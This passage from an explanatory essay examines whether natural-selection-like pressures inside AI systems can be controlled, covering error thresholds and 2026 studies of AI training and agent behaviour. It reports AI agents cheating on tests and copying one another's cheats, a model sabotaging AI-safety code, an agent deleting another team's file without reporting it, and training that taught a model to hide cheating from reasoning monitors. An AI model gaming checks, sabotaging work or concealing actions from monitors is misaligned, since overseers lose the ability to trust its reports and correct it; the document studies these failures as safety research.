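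In the argument from selection against the controller, the calculation about escapers included no new arrivals, so a good enough controller drove the number of escapers toward zero. With new arrivals, it can only keep them rare, which may or may not be acceptable. If each unwanted part has a one in a billion chance per day of causing human extinction, 500 of them would give a risk of about 9% over the 500 years Ellen suggests as a standard. Removing 15% of the unwanted parts a day instead of 7% would reduce the risk to about 2%.

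New arrivals may also become more frequent. In *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026) studies a permitted population of AI agents that occasionally produces unauthorised copies. He proves that if the permitted population grows, the expected number of unauthorised copies can grow without limit even though each one leaves fewer than one successor on average. Suppose the permitted agents increase by 10% a generation, each produces an unauthorised copy once in a thousand generations, and each unauthorised copy leaves 0.9 successors. The unauthorised copies will settle at about 0.5% of the number of permitted agents, and so will also increase by 10% a generation. A controller that was good enough for a small system would have to improve as the system grew.

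Cadotte also shows why testing each variant separately can mislead. Suppose that each member of two variants leaves 0.9 successors on average and also helps the other variant produce 0.2 more. Either variant would die out alone, but if 100 of each live together, the next generation will have 110 of each. A controller therefore can't measure a single g for either variant, which supports Ellen's point that a variant's advantage depends on its surroundings.

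### Variants the controller cannot see

Ellen could accept the whole model and reply that for some variants c is close to zero. The controller cannot remove a variant it cannot detect, however fast it removes the others.

How soon this causes trouble depends on how many variants are undetectable. Suppose ten new variants arise each day and one in a thousand is undetectable, so an undetectable one arises every 100 days on average. If each undetectable variant has a 5% advantage and we treat each day as a generation, about one in ten will take hold. An undetectable variant then takes hold roughly every three years and fills the system about a year later. If only one variant in a million is undetectable, the average wait for one to take hold is about 2,700 years.

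Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth for a machine that does not yet exist. Ellen expects a high figure, because repairing copying errors does not correct errors of function. Harris adds that if deceiving human evaluators helps an AI get copied, selection will favour deception as well as ability. He suggests using objective tests instead of human judgement to decide which AIs to copy.

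But a variant is easier to find once it has spread. Suppose the controller takes apart 1,000 of the billion parts each day, chosen at random, and would recognise the variant if it saw it. At 5% growth a day, it will probably have found one by the time there are 50,000 copies, which is 0.005% of the system. It can then search for the rest. To escape this kind of check, a variant must look harmless even under close inspection, and its effects must look harmless until it is too late to reverse them. Such variants may well exist, but they are a much smaller class than those a routine scan would miss.

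### Redundancy, single systems and time

People who commented on Ellen's essays often asked why an AI could not protect itself with spare copies. One suggested storing all of its code in every part, as almost every cell in the body stores a full set of DNA. The parts could then compare copies and correct any that differed.

Redundant copies protect extremely well against independent errors. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong in a given month, the chance that at least two go wrong is about three in a trillion. But if even one error in a thousand affects all three copies at once, the chance of failure rises to about one in a billion, over 300 times as high. Beyond a certain point, more copies hardly help, and engineers have to look for causes the copies share, such as something the AI has learned and sent to all its parts.

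Mitchell Porter, who argued with Ellen, wanted safeguards so redundant that an accident would require all of them to fail at once. He thought a superintelligent AI might use them to stay stable for aeons. Ellen replied, much as with the earlier proposal of backups, that a learning machine will outgrow the safeguards its designers gave it. That is a reason to redesign the safeguards as the machine changes. The objection would defeat Porter's proposal only if the machine always changed faster than it could redesign its safeguards.

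Another commenter asked how a single AI with no rivals could evolve, since selection seems to need a population in which some members die out. Ellen again replied that the AI's parts form a population. The Price equation supports Ellen, because it applies to racks as well as to animals. It also shows that a single AI could limit this selection by replacing every part from the same master file, which would keep the covariance near zero. Rival companies can't simply agree to do this, but one system that controls its own factories might be able to.

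Porter also gave examples of restraint, such as India's Hindu majority, which has refrained from eating cattle for many centuries although it could gain food by doing so. An AI civilisation might have a similar taboo against exploiting the biosphere. Ellen replied that a few thousand years is short in evolutionary terms, that cows and people need much the same environment, and that nearly every machine would have to obey the taboo. The last point is the most serious, because one group of machines that ignored the taboo could outgrow the others, whereas one family that eats beef doesn't end the custom. Still, the other machines might stop the group while it was small, so enforcement matters more than perfect obedience.

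Some readers agreed with Ellen about the direction in which selection pushes but doubted that it would act quickly. One compared the argument to saying that the second law of thermodynamics makes human extinction inevitable, which is true but doesn't tell us when. This reader thought selection inside a superintelligent AI might be too weak to have a measurable effect before the sun dies.

Ellen answered that code can spread between existing machines. If a change could spread only when parts wore out, and parts lasted five years, 768 generations would take 3,840 years, compared with 32 days if software copied itself every hour. But the same connections can carry a correction just as quickly, so faster copying raises c as well as g.

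Ellen also cites the growth in energy use to support an extinction date within hundreds of years. Ellen says that if this growth continued on its present curve, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. Growth of 3% a year would indeed multiply energy use about 136,000-fold in 400 years. But the same calculation would apply to a civilisation without AI, and it isn't evidence of how fast selection would change a machine's parts.

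Porter mainly objected that Ellen had shown that control is difficult, but not that it is impossible. He thought we could easily describe simple worlds in which a controller succeeds, and asked why no possible mind could succeed in ours. Ellen answered that control works through a limited set of sensors and actuators, while selection works through every physical effect a machine has, so control can reach only a tiny part of what selection can.

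That comparison is true, but most of a machine's effects make no difference to which parts get copied, so the controller can ignore them when dealing with selection. Holding selection back depends on whether the controller can remove harmful variants faster than they spread. Another reader told Ellen that the claim that selection would overwhelm control seemed more asserted than proven. Ellen asked critics to show that selection is simple enough for a machine to model. But someone who says control is impossible has to prove it, and Porter claimed only that control might succeed. He still called the alignment of superintelligent AI the most consequential problem in the world.

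### The error threshold

The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971 how accurate copying must be for selection to preserve a long message. Suppose the best version of a sequence has L letters and leaves σ times as many copies as other versions. If each letter has a chance μ of changing, a copy is perfect with probability (1 − μ)^L. The best version can persist only if

σ(1 − μ)^L > 1

which is roughly the same as μL < ln σ. This limit is the error threshold. If a sequence of 10,000 letters leaves twice as many copies as its rivals, it can tolerate about one error in 14,400 letters. With more errors than that, it loses perfect copies faster than it can replace them, and the population dissolves into a cloud of variants. Copying a thousand times as accurately allows a message a thousand times as long.

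This is encouraging for error correction, because a controller doesn't have to be perfect to stay below the threshold. But staying below it preserves whichever version leaves the most copies, which may not be the one people chose. If the chosen version has no advantage, σ is 1, ln σ is zero, and any errors will eventually erode it, as they eroded the facts in Hintze's models. The controller therefore has to create the advantage. If it removes half of the faulty copies in each round, a correct copy leaves twice as many surviving copies as a faulty one, or about 1.9 times as many if the faulty ones would otherwise spread 5% faster.

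High error rates can also change which version wins. Caltech describes an experiment with digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs. Researchers took 12 pairs in which one program copied itself about 1.5 times as fast as the other, and let each pair compete at various mutation rates. At high enough rates, the slower program won in all 12 pairs because mutations did it less damage. Harris reports that experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect, which biologists call survival of the flattest. A designer who expects errors should therefore prefer a form of honesty that survives small changes, even if a more delicate design would perform better.

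### How bodies suppress selection among their cells

Human cells show how far error correction can go. The enzymes that copy DNA insert a wrong letter about once in 100,000, which would mean about 60,000 errors each time a cell divided. They correct about 99% of these as they go, and a second repair system then removes most of the rest, leaving about one error in a billion letters, or roughly six per division.

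An adult has about 30 trillion cells and replaces some 300 billion of them a day, so the body makes around 10 million billion new cells over a long life. Any of them could in principle start a tumour. Yet cancer causes only about one death in six worldwide, mostly in old age. That is one fatal tumour for every 60 million billion new cells.

DNA repair alone could not achieve this, because some errors always get through. Cadotte, drawing on the biologists Leo Buss, Richard Michod and Denis Roze, describes other defences. Many cells lose the ability to divide once they specialise. Damaged cells destroy themselves, and other cells restrain those that multiply too much. These defences respond to what a cell does as well as to its DNA, and the body doesn't need a list of every harmful mutation. So Ellen is right that checking the code is not enough, but a controller can also correct errors of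 function, at least in a system built to make them visible.

Larger animals seem to have needed stronger defences against cancer. Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die, while people have one from each parent. Most of the extra copies are incomplete, and biologists still disagree about how much they help.

But no body controls its cells forever. Animal lineages have lasted for hundreds of millions of years because each new animal starts from a single cell, and the parent's tumours almost always die with the parent. A few contagious cancers, in dogs and Tasmanian devils, survive by spreading to other animals. An AI could use the same method by regularly rebuilding its parts from a trusted original, but it would lose anything it had learned since that original was made, and it would need trustworthy machines to do the rebuilding.

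Ellen replies to such comparisons, as with *Toxoplasma*, that an animal benefits from its own defences, while a machine gains nothing from a safeguard that only protects people. The difference is real, since evolution has maintained the body's defences by removing the animals in which they failed, whereas people would have to maintain an AI's safeguards deliberately. But this objection is about who maintains the safeguards, and the body still shows that a controller made of the same changeable parts as the thing it controls can succeed for decades.

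### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Experimental evidence now supports Ellen's point about sideways spread. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to test whether they learn to cheat from one another.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier solutions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

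Some agents also began cheating without seeing an example. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this mainly to a sentence telling them that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When he showed that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

Vaid then arranged agents in 12 networks of 256. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, but not whether the system had accepted it. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, a relative increase of about 40% a round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

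One result shows that a bad variant can still spread after it is detected if it is not removed. Vaid had an AI reviewer read the solutions, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the file, and 59 of the 172 agents that read them went on to cheat. In the growth-and-removal model, c stayed close to zero even though the reviewer detected nearly every cheat. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread.

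Other defences worked better. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted a cheat, warnings came too late, and 82% of agents cheated anyway. The choice of model also mattered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

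Cheats spread through the networks by imitation, which by itself is not natural selection. Agents read the cheats and changed their behaviour, but cheating agents did not leave more successors than honest ones. In Price's equation, the covariance between cheating and the number of successors was zero, and the whole change was in the second term, which covers changes between one generation and the next. The models' weights, the numbers set by training, never changed.

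The habit also disappeared too quickly for selection to accumulate such changes. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. In another experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

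The accepted and rejected labels brought the experiments closer to selection among the cheats themselves, because agents copied cheats the system had accepted more often than those it had rejected. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models a stronger version of this, in which 512 users run AI assistants and the less successful users copy the methods of the more successful. Successful methods then become more common in each generation, whether or not anyone intends this.

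For selection to change the models, the effect would have to reach their successors. Like *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats training as development, and selection as people's choice of which trained models to keep, copy and build on. Suppose a company trained its next model on whatever code its tests had accepted, including the cheats, and kept the models that passed the most tests. Cheating could then pass from one model to the next and affect which models had successors. Vaid calls it an open question whether accepted cheats that enter a training set would cause lasting harm. The company could reduce the danger by training only on code that also passed tests its agents had never seen.

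## How closely trained AI systems have been steered toward chosen traits

When agents in Vaid's experiments copied one another's cheats, the models' weights stayed the same. To make lasting changes to a model's traits, developers change its weights, nearly always by gradient descent. If gradient descent works much like natural selection, the arguments about what selection can and cannot do also apply to training.

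### Gradient descent and selection

Gradient descent starts from a measure of how wrong a model's output is. For each weight, the computer calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and by how much. It then changes all the weights a little:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

The slope is the change in error per unit change in that weight, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that developers choose.

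Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and outputs w times its input. If the input is 2, the right answer is 10 and w is 3, the model outputs 6, so the squared error is 16 and its slope with respect to w is −16. With a learning rate, η, of 0.05, one training step raises w to 3.8, which brings the output to 7.6 and the squared error down to 5.8. Another step raises w to 4.28 and cuts the squared error to 2.1.

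A breeder could solve this problem without calculating a slope, by making models with weights of 2.5, 3 and 3.5, keeping the best and making variants of it. This takes hardly any longer than following the slope when there is only one weight. But in a model with a billion weights, a small random step typically changes the error by only about a 30,000th as much as a step of the same length straight down the slope, and half the time it makes the error worse.

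Large populations do better than this because they try many variants at once. The biologist Russell Lande showed in 1976 that if a trait varies in a bell curve, selection changes its average by

V × slope of the logarithm of average fitness

where V is the heritable variance. This is almost the same rule as gradient descent, with V in place of the learning rate, and it is probably the best reason for treating the two processes as alike. But V is zero for any trait in which the population does not vary, so selection has to wait for mutation to supply variants. Gradient descent needs only one network.

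However, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection* that selection acquires information more efficiently than comparable processes in complex environments. They treat selection as a process by which a population gains information about its environment but loses growth in the process. For example, if half the moths in the polluted wood are dark at the start and nothing else limits their numbers, the population ends up about half as large as one that was all dark from the beginning.

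Control depends less on efficiency than on who sets the standard, and in training developers set it. A network in training has no rivals or offspring, so gradient descent favours a network that spreads itself only if spreading lowers the error. Developers can also stop training at any time.

Gradient descent does share some features with natural selection. It is cumulative, and it cannot distinguish between two aims that always earn the same score. It also changes traits that nobody was scoring, because each weight affects many behaviours.

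### Reinforcement learning

In supervised training, developers show a model the right answer, and gradient descent makes that answer more likely even if the model would almost never have produced it. Reinforcement learning is closer to selection, because the model makes several attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and gradient descent makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

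In an idealised version, each round of training multiplies the probability of every behaviour by a factor that rises with its score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This is the same calculation as for the moths. If a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, and the factor for cheating is twice the factor for honest work, the ratio of cheating to honest attempts doubles every round, and cheating becomes more common than honest work after seven rounds.

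This process can't make a behaviour more common if the behaviour never occurs. For example, in *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) trained a model for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 attempts per prompt, for a total of 51,200 attempts. A response with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would have about a 5% chance of appearing even once, so developers who want such a response usually have to demonstrate it first.

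Real models depart from the idealised rule because all their behaviours depend on the same weights. Making one response more likely also changes the model's responses to other prompts, including some that developers never used in training. This can spread good or bad traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, a question people had mostly argued about without mathematics.

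### Reducing ten failures in small models

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that developers can steer a model's traits. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure, including agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, stating something the model knows to be false, and obeying an instruction hidden in a document. They tried to improve small models, with about two to seven billion weights.

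Chen and colleagues gave the work to AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and shared the score with the others. The agents were not allowed to train the model on a stronger model's answers, and they could not see the test questions.

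For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The score for each failure is the geometric mean of the gap closed on its three to five tests, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. If a method closed 81% of the gap on one test and 1% on another, the ordinary average would be 41%, but the geometric mean would be 9%.

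The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures and largely preserved the models' abilities in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. For every failure, the best method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had not worked on. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

Progress varied widely between types of failure. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. For agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, two runs that Chen and colleagues used for comparison closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

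The comparison with people is not quite fair. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 experienced researchers and gave each up to eight hours to develop an idea, but the researchers could not test it and try again. The agents' best result was also the highest of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were all equally good and chance moved each score by about two points, the highest would typically be about five points too high. This doesn't account for the results on tests the agents never saw, but it makes the exact size of the improvement uncertain.

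Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent tried to exploit that noise by resubmitting a method in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

The experiment combined training with something like breeding. Gradient descent changed each model's weights, while the agents compared methods and built on the ones that scored best. People chose the tests, so this process pushed toward the traits they wanted, as far as the tests could measure those traits.

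Chen and colleagues then tried a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. A slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best data set had only about 2,400 examples. It raised the early version's score to 65% in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The released version, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

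These scores cover only the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that alignment research includes many tasks that are hard to supervise, so automated researchers could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident in a model they had failed to align. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing failures with established tests, but those may not be the failures that matter most in a superintelligent AI.

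### Training character and adjusting it from inside

Other researchers have tried to train desirable traits directly, instead of removing failures. In 2026 Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to reward traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. Their models also improved on several alignment tests that were not part of the training.

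OpenAI did not publish its training scenarios, so Samyani and Jozdien wrote their own and repeated the experiment on an open model with about 20 billion weights. The trained model did better in subjects outside its training and on general tests of alignment, and it was harder to corrupt by telling it to play a bad character. But the same method had much weaker effects on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that these newer models had less room for improvement and needed better training data.

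If a method works well on one model and poorly on another, developers can find out how much training will produce a given amount of honesty only by training the model and measuring the result.

A different approach changes a model's internal activity while it runs and leaves its weights alone. As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues recorded these numbers while a model answered questions under two kinds of instruction, such as to be evil or to be kind. The average difference between the two recordings gave them a direction, v, associated with the trait. They could then adjust the model's activity, a, by

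a′ = a + kv

A positive k strengthens the trait and a negative k weakens it. Changing k is the nearest thing developers have to a dial for a character trait, and it requires no training.

Large adjustments to a trait's strength made the models worse at unrelated tasks, because the internal values that represent a trait such as evil also represent other things. Runjin Chen and colleagues got better results by adding the direction for a bad trait to the model's activations during training on harmful data, then removing it afterwards. Because the added direction already supplied the trait, training created less pressure to build it into the weights.

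### Narrow training with broad effects

Foxes bred for tameness may also change in ways no one selected for, and training can have similar effects on AI. In the best-known example, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. None of the examples mentioned the assistant's values or harming people.

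Betley and colleagues then asked the model about subjects unrelated to code. In about 20% of its answers to selected questions, it gave malicious advice, said that AI should enslave humans, or otherwise behaved badly. The original model never did this on the same questions.

Insecure code alone did not cause the change. In another version of the experiment, the assistant wrote the same kind of code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not become broadly malicious. In the original version, gradient descent likely made the model more like an assistant that would secretly give people dangerous code, and such an assistant would probably behave badly elsewhere too.

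A model can also pick up broader bad behavior when nobody writes bad examples for it. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and around the same time it began to behave badly in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

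When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75–90%. The same reward could therefore produce quite different characters, depending on what cheating implied about the model.

Emergent misalignment is also fairly easy to reverse, at least when developers know about it. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour. These results suggest that training can change more than its target, but they don't suggest that a model with a bad trait can't be corrected.

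Developers could plan for side effects if they knew which ones to expect. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a test of how well people can predict them. A research group trained models to have more or less of each of 24 traits and measured the effect on all 24, which gave 1,152 effects to predict.

They invited other people to submit forecasts before seeing the results, and scored each forecast by how well it ranked the effects. A score of zero meant the forecast was no better than chance, and noise in the measurements limited the highest possible score to about 0.85. The winning entry, called Quine, scored 0.36 but left 672 effects blank. When the group counted those blanks as predictions of no effect, a theory based on human psychology came first with 0.30.

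Breeders can estimate correlated responses from the animals they already have. Predicting the side effects of AI training is still far from reliable, so developers have to find many of them by testing and can easily miss one they did not think to test for.

### How often current agents cheat

Experiments on chosen failures show what developers can change when they try. We can see how well they have done with the models they release by looking at how often those models cheat.

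For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the AI security company Gray Swan put agents from 20 models through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and recorded the share of runs in which each agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios covered 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

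| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Presumably none of these developers wanted their agents to cheat. The low scores show that a capable agent can avoid most of the cheating that Gray Swan tests for. The high scores show that companies still release agents that cheat often. Google's scores also vary greatly, so a company's general methods don't guarantee the same result in each of its models. We can't tell from the scores which part of a model's training caused the differences.

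An average over 25 scenarios does not show how cheating is distributed among them. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario gets the same score as one that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Someone whose work resembles that one scenario would find the second agent much less reliable.

Testers can also miss cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for it in records of agents' reasoning and actions during evaluations. The institute refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked its output against cases that people had identified. It still treats its results as minimum estimates of cheating because the monitor may miss some cases.

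### A penalty that hid the cheating

A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning works only if the agent writes down what it is doing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well as its solutions.

Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. Someone who looked only at the reasoning might have thought that the penalty was working. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

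If those features are a good guide to how often the model cheated, for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46. The penalty probably caused this change, because in a comparable run where the scoring no longer considered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before.

Ellen predicts that selection will favour harmful variants that a controller cannot detect. Something similar happened here, although there was no population of competing parts. The training penalised visible signs of cheating, so it favoured cheating that left fewer signs. In the model of growth and removal, this is a fall in the removal rate, c. But the developers caused this fall themselves, and could stop it by changing what they penalised.

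In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticises Anthropic for accidents similar to Google's. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) Redwood adds that even selecting against cheating that developers can see may push a model toward cheating they are likely to miss.

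That would make a low score for cheating harder to interpret. It might mean that a model rarely cheats, or that it cheats mostly in ways the test does not cover. Developers can investigate this by keeping some tests out of training, as Chen and colleagues did. If scores improve only on the tests that guided the training, the model has probably learned to pass those tests.

### How precise the steering has been

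These researchers changed chosen traits substantially, but none of them aimed for exact control. Most tried to reduce a bad trait as much as possible rather than to set a trait at a chosen level and hold it there.

The developer described earlier wants an assistant to lie in fewer than one conversation in ten thousand over a year. Gray Swan's figures measure cheating on tasks, which is a different failing, but they give some idea of how demanding that standard is. The best score, 0.8%, is 80 times as high. At that rate, a company whose agents ran a million tasks a day would have 8,000 cheats a day, compared with 100 at one in ten thousand.

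A company could get closer to the target by adding a monitor. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of tasks and a monitor stops 99% of its cheats, cheats will get through in only 0.008% of tasks, which is within the target. But the monitor might depend on the agent's written reasoning. If the agent fails to mention 36.4% of its cheats there, like the model in Google's accident, the monitor will miss cheats in about 0.3% of tasks, which is 29 times the target. How precisely a company can control its agents therefore depends on how good each method is and on whether the methods fail together.

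In one respect, a trait is easier to keep steady for a year in an AI model than in a population of animals. Developers usually leave a released model's weights unchanged, so the model itself does not drift. However, the work people give it, the other agents it interacts with and the tricks people try on it do change. When the developer replaces the model, the new one may have different traits, so the developer will have to measure them again.

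Holding traits steady indefinitely is a much harder standard, and experiments like these can hardly test it. The longest of Chen and colleagues' searches lasted a week, while Ellen is concerned with machines that maintain and retrain themselves for centuries, possibly with no person choosing the scores. Better training could help such a system start with good traits and give its controller a fast way to correct bad ones, but it would not settle whether the controller could keep recognising which traits needed correcting.

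Chen and colleagues' agents did a small part of that controller's job by designing training that made other models behave better. But people chose the ten failures and the tests for them, and a separate program checked the agents' methods for cheating before any training began.
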